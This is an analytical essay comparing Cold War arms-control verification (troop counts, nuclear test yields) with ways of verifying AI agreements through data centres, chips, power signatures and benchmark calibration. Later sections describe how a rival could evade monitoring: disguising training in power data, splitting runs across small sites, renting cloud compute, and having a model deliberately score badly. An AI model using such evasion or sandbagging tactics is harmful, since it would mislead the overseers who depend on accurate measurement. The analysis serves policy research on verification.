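From 1973 to 1989, negotiators in Vienna tried and failed to do the same for soldiers. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were discussing Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in central Europe, from the Netherlands to Poland. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes their opening positions. NATO thought the Pact had far more troops and wanted both sides to reduce to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Pact said the two sides were already equal and proposed that each cut about 17%.

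Under a common ceiling, the size of each side's cut depends on how many troops it starts with. NATO presented its estimate of Pact forces in 1973. The Pact gave no figures of its own until June 1976, and they were very different from NATO's.

| Ground troops | NATO | Pact, by its own count | Pact, by NATO's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 791,000 | 805,000 | over 960,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 91,000 | 105,000 | over 260,000 |

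The deal was a fairly even trade by the Pact's count, but by NATO's count the Pact would have had to send home nearly three times as many soldiers as NATO. The Pact's alternative, a 17% cut on both sides, favored the Pact by NATO's count, because it would only have reduced the Pact's lead from about 169,000 soldiers to 140,000.

In June 1978, the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, but only if NATO accepted its figures. The two alliances now agreed on equal forces and on the ceiling, but they still had no deal. When they updated their figures in 1980, the difference was again about 150,000.

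Brady suggests that the two sides were counting different people. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do. More detailed figures might have shown where the difference lay, and a first breakdown in 1978 narrowed it down mainly to the Soviet and Polish forces. But the Pact suspected that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised, and NATO couldn't promise that further details would settle it.

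NATO's own figures were not very reliable. *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a secret paper for the White House, admits that American intelligence had "no direct means of counting men". Analysts identified military units and estimated how many people each contained. They were confident they would notice any change in Pact units large enough to threaten NATO, but they might miss several tens of thousands of extra men.

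Other American documents show how much the totals depended on definitions. In December 1973, the CIA (1973) raised its estimate of Polish air force personnel from 25,000 to 60,500. It also left out 120,000 to 175,000 border guards and security troops, some of whom had tanks. Including them would have changed the total by about as many people as were in dispute with the Pact. A decade later, *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) added soldiers who worked in shops, officers' clubs, sports teams and bands, and warned that some people might be counted twice. NATO's members also disagreed among themselves. Instructions in CIA files told American delegates to a NATO conference to enter a formal reservation if the others voted for a much higher total.

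The dispute over numbers may not have been what blocked the deal. The Soviets said that NATO was using a bogus issue to stall, and the charge had some basis. American governments had wanted the talks partly as an argument against members of Congress who were calling for troops to come home, and for that purpose the talks only had to continue. The two sides also disagreed about inspections and about separate limits on the West German army. Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, finds that the Pact was trying to preserve its advantages while holding back West Germany. Probably neither side wanted an agreement badly enough to give way on the numbers, and uncertainty about the true figures allowed both to keep their positions.

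To get around the problem, American officials considered making the first cuts before the two sides settled the totals. The United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. These cuts did not depend on anyone's estimate. But if the sides then failed to agree on the totals, the United States might find it politically impossible to send its soldiers back.

In October 1988, a British minister complained that the Warsaw Pact still had not published proper data, according to Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Central Front Forces*. The Pact published its figures three months later. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reports that the Pact claimed 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO had estimated. The Pact put its own troops in and around Europe at 3.6 million and NATO's at 3.7 million, while NATO's figures were 3.1 million and 2.2 million. Most of the difference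 in troop numbers arose because the Pact had included navies and air forces.

American officials thought the East Bloc's new figures were close enough to be useful in the next round of talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. Those talks produced the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft but not soldiers.

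### Who checks whom

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, compares 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty has two parties, they inspect each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties use inspectors from an international organisation about 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-party treaties. These organisations are also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

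Andersson Sundén and colleagues find ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two parties. They conclude that a similar clause would be new in a treaty with many parties. That seems to be wrong, because Article XV of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, which had 22 parties at the start, forbids both. The study came out of a two-day workshop and appeared as a blog post, so a gap in the data wouldn't be surprising. It also records what negotiators wrote down, which governments did not always follow.

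Still, the broad pattern is plausible. A promise not to interfere with satellites most benefits countries that have them, which for much of the Cold War meant the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and China are in a similar position today. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect governments would do some of the AI monitoring themselves, for example by tracking chips and electricity use.

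### What AI rivals could borrow

The closest AI equivalent of a missile silo is a large data centre, which satellites can also see. Rivals could agree not to hide data centres under false roofs or disguise their power supplies, just as the SALT parties agreed not to hide silos. The SALT II rule on encryption would be harder to copy, because missile engineers could do without encrypting some of their telemetry, but AI companies encrypt their data to protect it from thieves and competitors. The parties would have to list in advance exactly which data they needed to see, which the SALT II rule did not do.

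A count of data centres would also go out of date much faster than a count of silos. Multiple warheads might make one missile equivalent to three or ten. AI methods have become an estimated two to six times more efficient each year. If that continued for five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, the same chips could do work that would now take 32 to 7,776 times as many. Rivals also had warning of new silos, since a site took about two years to build. A developer can copy a finished model in hours and run it in existing data centres.

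AI capability cannot be counted the way missile launchers can. It is more like the soldiers in central Europe, whose numbers analysts had to infer and whose definition was in dispute. The two alliances' counts of Warsaw Pact ground troops differed by roughly a sixth, which helped prevent a deal at the Vienna talks. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 model trails the best American ones range from two months to eight. A treaty that required the United States and China to agree on the size of that gap first could easily fail for the same reason.

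SALT I suggests that AI rivals might not need to agree on a shared measure. One side could have more chips and the other better methods, and both might accept the bargain, as Nixon and Brezhnev accepted unequal numbers of launchers. But nuclear rivals could tolerate inequality more easily, because a country with 1,710 launchers could still destroy one with 2,358, and a few hundred more on either side would not have changed that. If a small lead in AI can grow quickly into a large one, as some people who worry about an AI race expect, governments will find it much harder to tolerate a rough balance.

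## What does the dispute over nuclear test yields show about measuring from a distance?

During the 1980s, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. It had estimated the explosions' yields from tremors, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada. Even after a partial correction, the formula gave figures much too high for the main Soviet test site.

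Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to a *yield* (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, so the Americans raised their offer before the Soviets had replied. Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Since weapon designers can't predict yields exactly, the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

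### From a tremor to a yield

A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the United States could record Soviet tests from outside the country. Analysts measured the *P wave*, a compression wave that usually arrives first, and averaged readings from many stations to get a magnitude, mb. They then worked out the yield, Y, in kilotons, from a formula of this form:

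mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The constants a and b come from explosions whose yields are already known. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but they knew hardly any Soviet yields.

The same bomb produces a larger tremor in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the P wave's energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so the wave loses much less energy there.

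Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site:

- **Eastern Kazakhstan:** mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)
- **Nevada:** mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y)

Suppose the Soviets set off an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula will calculate log₁₀(Y) as (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, which gives a yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

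The analyst can fix this by subtracting a *bias correction* from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The American government kept its own constants secret, but with the published ones, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would give these results:

| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
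| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

Each 0.1 of magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a small disagreement about rock becomes a large one about bombs.

The Americans had evidence of the problem long before the treaty. In 1965, they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock also absorbs less energy than in Nevada. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

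### The argument over the correction

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors nuclear tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) says the government adopted a correction of 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

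The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That was a reasonable aim for an air force, but it made false accusations more likely. With a correction of 0.2, a test at the legal limit would look like a 264-kiloton violation. The government later increased the correction several times, but it kept accusing the Soviets of "likely" violations from 1981 until 1990. People who believed the Soviets were cheating estimated the largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

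The accusers had a serious argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any correction "at best an educated guess", because the Americans had no Soviet explosions of known yield to compare with. It pointed out that analysts could still compare Soviet tests at the same site, since the same rock would affect them all. The largest magnitudes in Kazakhstan rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976. If the earlier tests were already at the limit, the later ones must have exceeded it.

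But the Soviets may not have been testing up to the limit at first. By the Kazakhstan formula above, a magnitude of 5.8 means only about 63 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions speculation that the Soviets had moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic island. Comparing tests at one site can show that they grew, but not how big they were unless at least one yield is known.

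Seismologists could check the correction in other ways. Large explosions also produce *Rayleigh waves*, which travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both P waves and Rayleigh waves. Without a correction, the Nevada formula gave P-wave estimates three to four times as high as the Rayleigh-wave estimates. For the Kazakhstan tests, the two agreed best when the correction was about 0.45. Hot rock also slows P waves, and the Soviets had for decades published wave arrival times at a station near their test site, which gave a correction of 0.45 as well.

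This evidence strongly suggests that the official correction was too small, though it didn't clear the Soviets of every breach. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the largest Kazakhstan tests at about 175 kilotons on average, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought slight errors in the formula or differences in the rock might account for the excess. Another calculation, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, gives an average of 153 kilotons for the six largest. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

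Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviets, also found the pattern consistent with the limit. Yet in June 1988, the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that a violation was likely. Asked why, he said the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Being unable to verify compliance is a good reason to want better measurements, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

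Van der Vink and Paine think the real dispute was about whether to ban nuclear tests altogether. The agencies that judged whether treaties limiting nuclear tests could be verified also opposed further limits. In 1987, the White House rejected a proposal for 12 American seismic stations on Soviet territory, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there. Neither writer was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own stations around the Soviet test site. But a former Pentagon official made much the same point in 1988, writing that some of his colleagues welcomed long technical arguments because they would delay a complete ban.

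Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* in 1987 that the error that affected the accusations had also led Americans to generally overestimate the power of Soviet warheads, since they judged the weapons partly from the tests.

### Measuring at each other's sites

The simplest remedy was a *calibration shot*, an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. Analysts could compare its magnitude with its yield and correct their formula. For this purpose, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. American senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields, so the treaty stayed unratified and the two sides didn't exchange the data that might have reassured the senators. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the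 other's announced yields.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the engineers can estimate the yield from this rate if they know the type of surrounding rock and the exact position of the cable. For yields near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

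| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range for a true yield of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, as officials described them | 2 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Several kinds of seismic wave, no calibration | 1.5–1.6 | about 95–240 kilotons |
| Several kinds of seismic wave, with calibration | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |

About 95% of measurements should fall within each range. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be no more accurate than seismic methods once the site had been calibrated. CORRTEX also needs foreign engineers at every test and can't detect a secret one. The Office considered CORRTEX better suited to measuring a few calibration shots, after which seismic stations could measure the remaining tests.

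In 1988, the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The first explosion was in Nevada in August. The American CORRTEX cables gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. American officials insisted that the test had been legal, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' favourite instrument had shown a "violation". The readings didn't conflict, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 155 is consistent with any yield from about 119 to 202 kilotons.

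The second explosion took place in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the measurements made on site. They concluded that this supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. One explosion can't establish the yields of 200 others, but this one tested the corrected formula against a yield that both governments had helped to measure.

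In February 1990, the American government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The two countries completed new verification protocols that allowed on-site measurement, and in September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. It came into force that December, more than 16 years after Nixon had signed it. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reported that American and Russian seismologists knew the yields at the major test sites.

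### Calibration shots for AI

An AI benchmark could have a similar bias. Its designers usually try out the tasks, prompts and harness on the models they know best, which are often their own country's. If these suit American models better, a Chinese model of equal capability will get a lower score.

| Nuclear testing | AI testing |
|---|---|
| Yield | Capability |
| Seismic magnitude | Benchmark score |
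| The rock between bomb and seismometer | Harness, prompts, language and choice of tasks |
| Explosion of known yield | Reference model that both sides test |
| CORRTEX cable | Nothing comparable |

An AI benchmark might be biased in the opposite direction from the yield measurements in Kazakhstan, which made the rival look too strong. A benchmark that makes the rival look too weak could be more dangerous, because a government relying on it would believe it had a comfortable lead when it had none.

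Adding more benchmarks wouldn't necessarily help. Averaging reduces random error, but all the P-wave readings from Kazakhstan were too high for the same reason, and ten benchmarks built around the same models could all be wrong in the same direction.

Jointly tested reference models could serve as calibration shots. Suppose North and South each supply one older model, and South's model scores 60% when North's institute runs it in North's harness. South's engineers then run it on the same tasks while North's experts watch, and it scores 72%. North now knows that its harness lowers this model's score by 12 points, and can look for the cause or allow for a similar loss when it tests South's newer models. South would learn the same about its own harness from North's model. CAISI already does a little of this when it reproduces Chinese developers' published scores.

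The reference models can be old and public, just as a calibration shot can use an existing weapon design. A few closely supervised tests of old models might make later remote tests more believable. But both sides would have to want an accurate answer, and a government may be slow to correct a benchmark that overrates its own companies' models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Yield is a single physical quantity that doesn't depend on who measures it, so when the seismic and CORRTEX estimates differed, the two sides were at least disagreeing about the same number. They could also check both methods against chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, which is accurate to about 10%.

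North and South can use reference models to measure how much a harness or a prompt lowers a score, but not to decide which tasks belong in the test. If North's benchmark consists mostly of programming and South's mostly of science, both can measure accurately and still disagree about who leads. The two governments could compromise on the mix of tasks, but they would have no direct measurement, like the one from a cable buried near a nuclear test, to check whether the compromise was right.

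A correction for AI would also go out of date sooner. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, though even there a calibration shot is valid only for a limited area. Ringdal (1989) found a difference of 0.13 in magnitude between two parts of the same Soviet site, enough to make a bomb look about 50% bigger in one part than in the other. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor far more than those two areas differ from each other. For example, tests of an older model might not have shown at all how much the standard harness would lower GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

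Cheating would also be easier with AI models than with nuclear tests. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered this a problem mainly for tests below 10 kilotons. A developer can make a model of any size score badly, and it could supply a reference model that responds to the rival's harness quite differently from its best model. Seismometers around the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion without the testing country's cooperation, but if a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have no score to correct.

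## What can outsiders learn about a rival's training runs?

Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, but training it takes buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide. To work out the model's capability from these, an analyst has to find the site, identify the chips, decide whether they are training a model or serving customers, estimate the compute, and judge what a developer could do with that much. Each step relies on the one before, so errors build up.

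Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of checking on a rival by whose cooperation they need. Three need the rival to admit inspectors, and two need chipmakers to build tracking or reporting into their products. The other five need nobody's permission. Wasil and colleagues call these national technical means, extending the Cold War term to cover informants and bank records as well as satellites.

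| Method | What analysts look for | How a rival could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling equipment, heat, construction work | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity use typical of a large cluster of chips | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Sudden imports of advanced chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
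| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders willing to report a secret project | Keep the project small and its staff isolated |

### Finding the site

The largest AI data centres are easy to notice. In September 2026, the biggest that Epoch AI knew of was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. By November, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

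Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers hear of data centre sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases. They then search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory is unlikely to have all three. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Cooling is especially useful evidence because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating are hard to hide.

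On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. That is a lot for a small organisation using public sources, but most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. An American air-quality permit may list every backup generator. Chinese analysts can presumably learn a good deal about American data centres from these permits, while American analysts have to rely more on satellites to study Chinese ones.

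These sites also belong to companies that weren't trying very hard to hide them. Researchers cited in *How to Catch a GPU* think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

Satellites can usually give at least a year's warning of a very large site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch's range of construction times, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. But the Chinese company Envision built the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Galaxy also has no conventional central chiller plants, so an analyst looking for the usual equipment might underestimate it. Even so, Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء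 الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes how Al Jazeera used satellite images to trace the site's change from farmland and a small village into a data centre over about 15 months.

### Counting the chips

No satellite can see the chips themselves, so Epoch estimates their number from the cooling. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and a company has little reason to install much more cooling than it needs. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same answer. From the cooling capacity, Epoch works out the power available for computing, and then

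number of chips = computing power supply / power needed per chip,

where the power per chip includes a share of the servers and networks around it.

At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, for example, Epoch AI had to rely heavily on images. Its *Huawei Horinger* dates each stage of the work. In June 2025, coloured smears in a satellite image showed that fans were turning on the first building's cooling towers. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above that building but not above the second, which still had a crane over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning too and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to about 170 MW.

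To identify the chips, Epoch looked at what Huawei had been selling and allowed for a delay between sale and installation. It estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Together they have about the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch also compared three estimates of the site's power capacity: 286 MW based on the cooling for four buildings (one not yet in use), 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators.

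An analyst who compared the Horinger and Colossus 2 data centers by power alone would overrate Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has about 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but only 7% as much computing capacity, because its chips do less computing per watt.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but the errors can be much larger when someone misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook one type of cooling unit for another and calculated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail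 how to interpret the images. That would matter to a rival government that wanted to check the results itself.

### Following sales and money

Sales records provide a separate check. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for estimating who owns which chips divides that revenue among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each company says it has spent. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million had Chinese owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, and could include enough untraced chips for several frontier training runs.

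A data centre needs a lot of specialised equipment besides chips, so the suppliers of that equipment may also have useful information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking their public statements and private documents.

Production figures, unlike demonstrations, can support an upper limit. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it could produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. That could reassure an American official somewhat, but it is a forecast, and it covers only chips that Huawei makes, not those that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

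Outsiders who rely on procurement documents may count chips that a rival hoped to buy but never obtained. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (July 2025) describes a Bloomberg investigation of tenders, investment approvals and company filings. These showed that Chinese companies planned to install about 115,000 Nvidia chips, which the United States had banned from sale to China, in data centres in the country's western deserts. American officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, and people familiar with the black market doubted that anyone could smuggle in 100,000.

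### Training a model or serving customers?

Running cooling fans show that a data centre is operating, but not what it is computing. The type of chip doesn't reveal this either. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets on 160,000 Huawei Chips to Power AI Push*, Huawei designed these chips for demanding work, but DeepSeek intends to use them only to run its models for users. The public knows of this intention only because unnamed people told Bloomberg. If DeepSeek used the chips for training instead, the site would look the same from above.

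A data center's owner may also not be its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but Anthropic as its user, and Trivium China (2026) describes the site as leased to Anthropic. An analyst who went by ownership would credit the wrong company with the site's compute. Even for a Google building, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as only the "speculative" user. Envision is building Galaxy for two unnamed internet companies.

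The electricity supply may offer a better clue. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, stop to exchange results and then calculate again, so the power they draw rises and falls about once a second. Chips serving customers handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use doesn't follow this regular cycle.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find this beat with a single power meter for the whole site. A simple test looks for a rhythm at one fixed frequency, but the rhythm of a real training run drifts, for instance when chips overheat, and an operator can easily make the drift worse on purpose. They therefore adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulated data centres, it detected at least 96% of undisguised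 training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one evaded detection: varying the amount of work in each step enormously, which hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the tracker still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, a developer using this method needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

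The results are encouraging, but they come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips, and they gave one job 90% of the computing power. A *mixed-use cluster*, where training takes a quarter of the chips and customers use the rest, would presumably be harder to interpret. Other equipment that runs in a similar cycle could set off a false alarm.

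The meter must also take at least two readings a second, and the operator must not be able to tamper with it. A rival without permission to install a meter might steal data from the electricity grid, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but ordinary grid records would probably be far too coarse.

### Runs in many places

A developer can also make a training run harder to detect by splitting it among many data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that needs 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run and divides them among 20 data centres. Each would hold 5,000 chips and use about 6 MW, which is less than satellites can reliably detect. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW, so the government might not need to build new ones.

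Training across distant sites is slower because chips have to exchange results over longer connections. Scher and Thiergart still expect it to become practical, and think a government willing to break a treaty could easily afford a run that cost 30% more. Google had already trained its first Gemini models in several data centres, although these were connected by very fast links.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for secret sites. They also point out that most data centres contain no AI chips. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to other work, and some data centres held classified government networks that no country would want foreigners to inspect. The chip industry is much easier to watch, since fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that one company makes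 the most advanced machines for printing chips and only three make high-bandwidth memory.

The argument is convincing for new chips under an agreement. It is much less useful for chips that companies bought before tracking began, and less useful to a country acting alone. The United States can ask Nvidia where its chips went but can't expect Huawei to answer, while China can ask Huawei but can't expect an answer from Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data-centre construction.

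Outsiders could know where every chip is and still miss rented computing. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country through a cloud service, and neither a photograph of the building nor the chips' serial numbers would reveal the customer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing its companies rent. If the cloud companies keep a total, they don't publish it.

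### How much compute did the run use?

Suppose South has done well so far. It has found a site where North has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and it believes North spent 90 days there training a new model. (These figures are invented but realistic.) Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so they never reach their full speed. If North achieves 40% of it, the *utilisation* is 40%, and the run takes

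100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

since there are 86,400 seconds in a day.

But South doesn't know the utilisation, which could reasonably be from 30% to 50%. It also doesn't know how much of the cluster North used for this run. The share might be 100%, or 25% if customers and smaller experiments used the rest.

| | Utilisation | Share of the cluster | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
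| Lowest | 30% | 25% | 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| First estimate | 40% | 100% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Highest | 50% | 100% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The highest figure is about seven times the lowest. The first estimate is close to the top of the range because it mistakenly assumed that North used every chip. If a treaty forbade runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, South couldn't tell whether North had broken it.

This calculation also assumes that South has counted the chips correctly and knows how long the run lasted. If the count could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, as with many of Epoch's power estimates, the highest figure would be about 13 times the lowest.

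### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

Compute is a poor guide to capability partly because methods improve quickly. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and Thiergart use, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. South may be able to count North's chips, but it can't tell from photographs whether North's researchers have found a better method.

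The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made this problem obvious. According to DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had fully released the month before. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3. According to V3's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months. If those chips needed as much power as the H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example, the cluster would have used about 2.5 MW. Even if the cluster was part of a larger site, nobody could have identified the run in satellite images.

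To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek relied mainly on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at about $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3's final run. Neither figure includes research or failed experiments. An outsider who measured only V3's training would have missed this fairly cheap later stage, which greatly improved the model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognise from outside, because much of the computing goes into producing the model's attempts, and chips doing that are probably hard to tell from chips running the model for customers.

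Many people were surprised because they had assumed that a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips couldn't be so close. Secrecy played little part, since DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3's computing time in December. People who followed the company closely had most of the facts they needed.

Ranking models by training compute alone can give the wrong order, even if the measurements are exact and the models come from the same company. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because it focused on improving the later stages of training. GPT-5 was still the better model. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so this may have been a temporary exception, but a rival could hardly have known that at the time.

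Developers can also use more computing after training, by letting a model think for longer or running many copies together, as OpenAI did to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Chips that South has dismissed as serving North's customers could therefore add a lot to North's capabilities.

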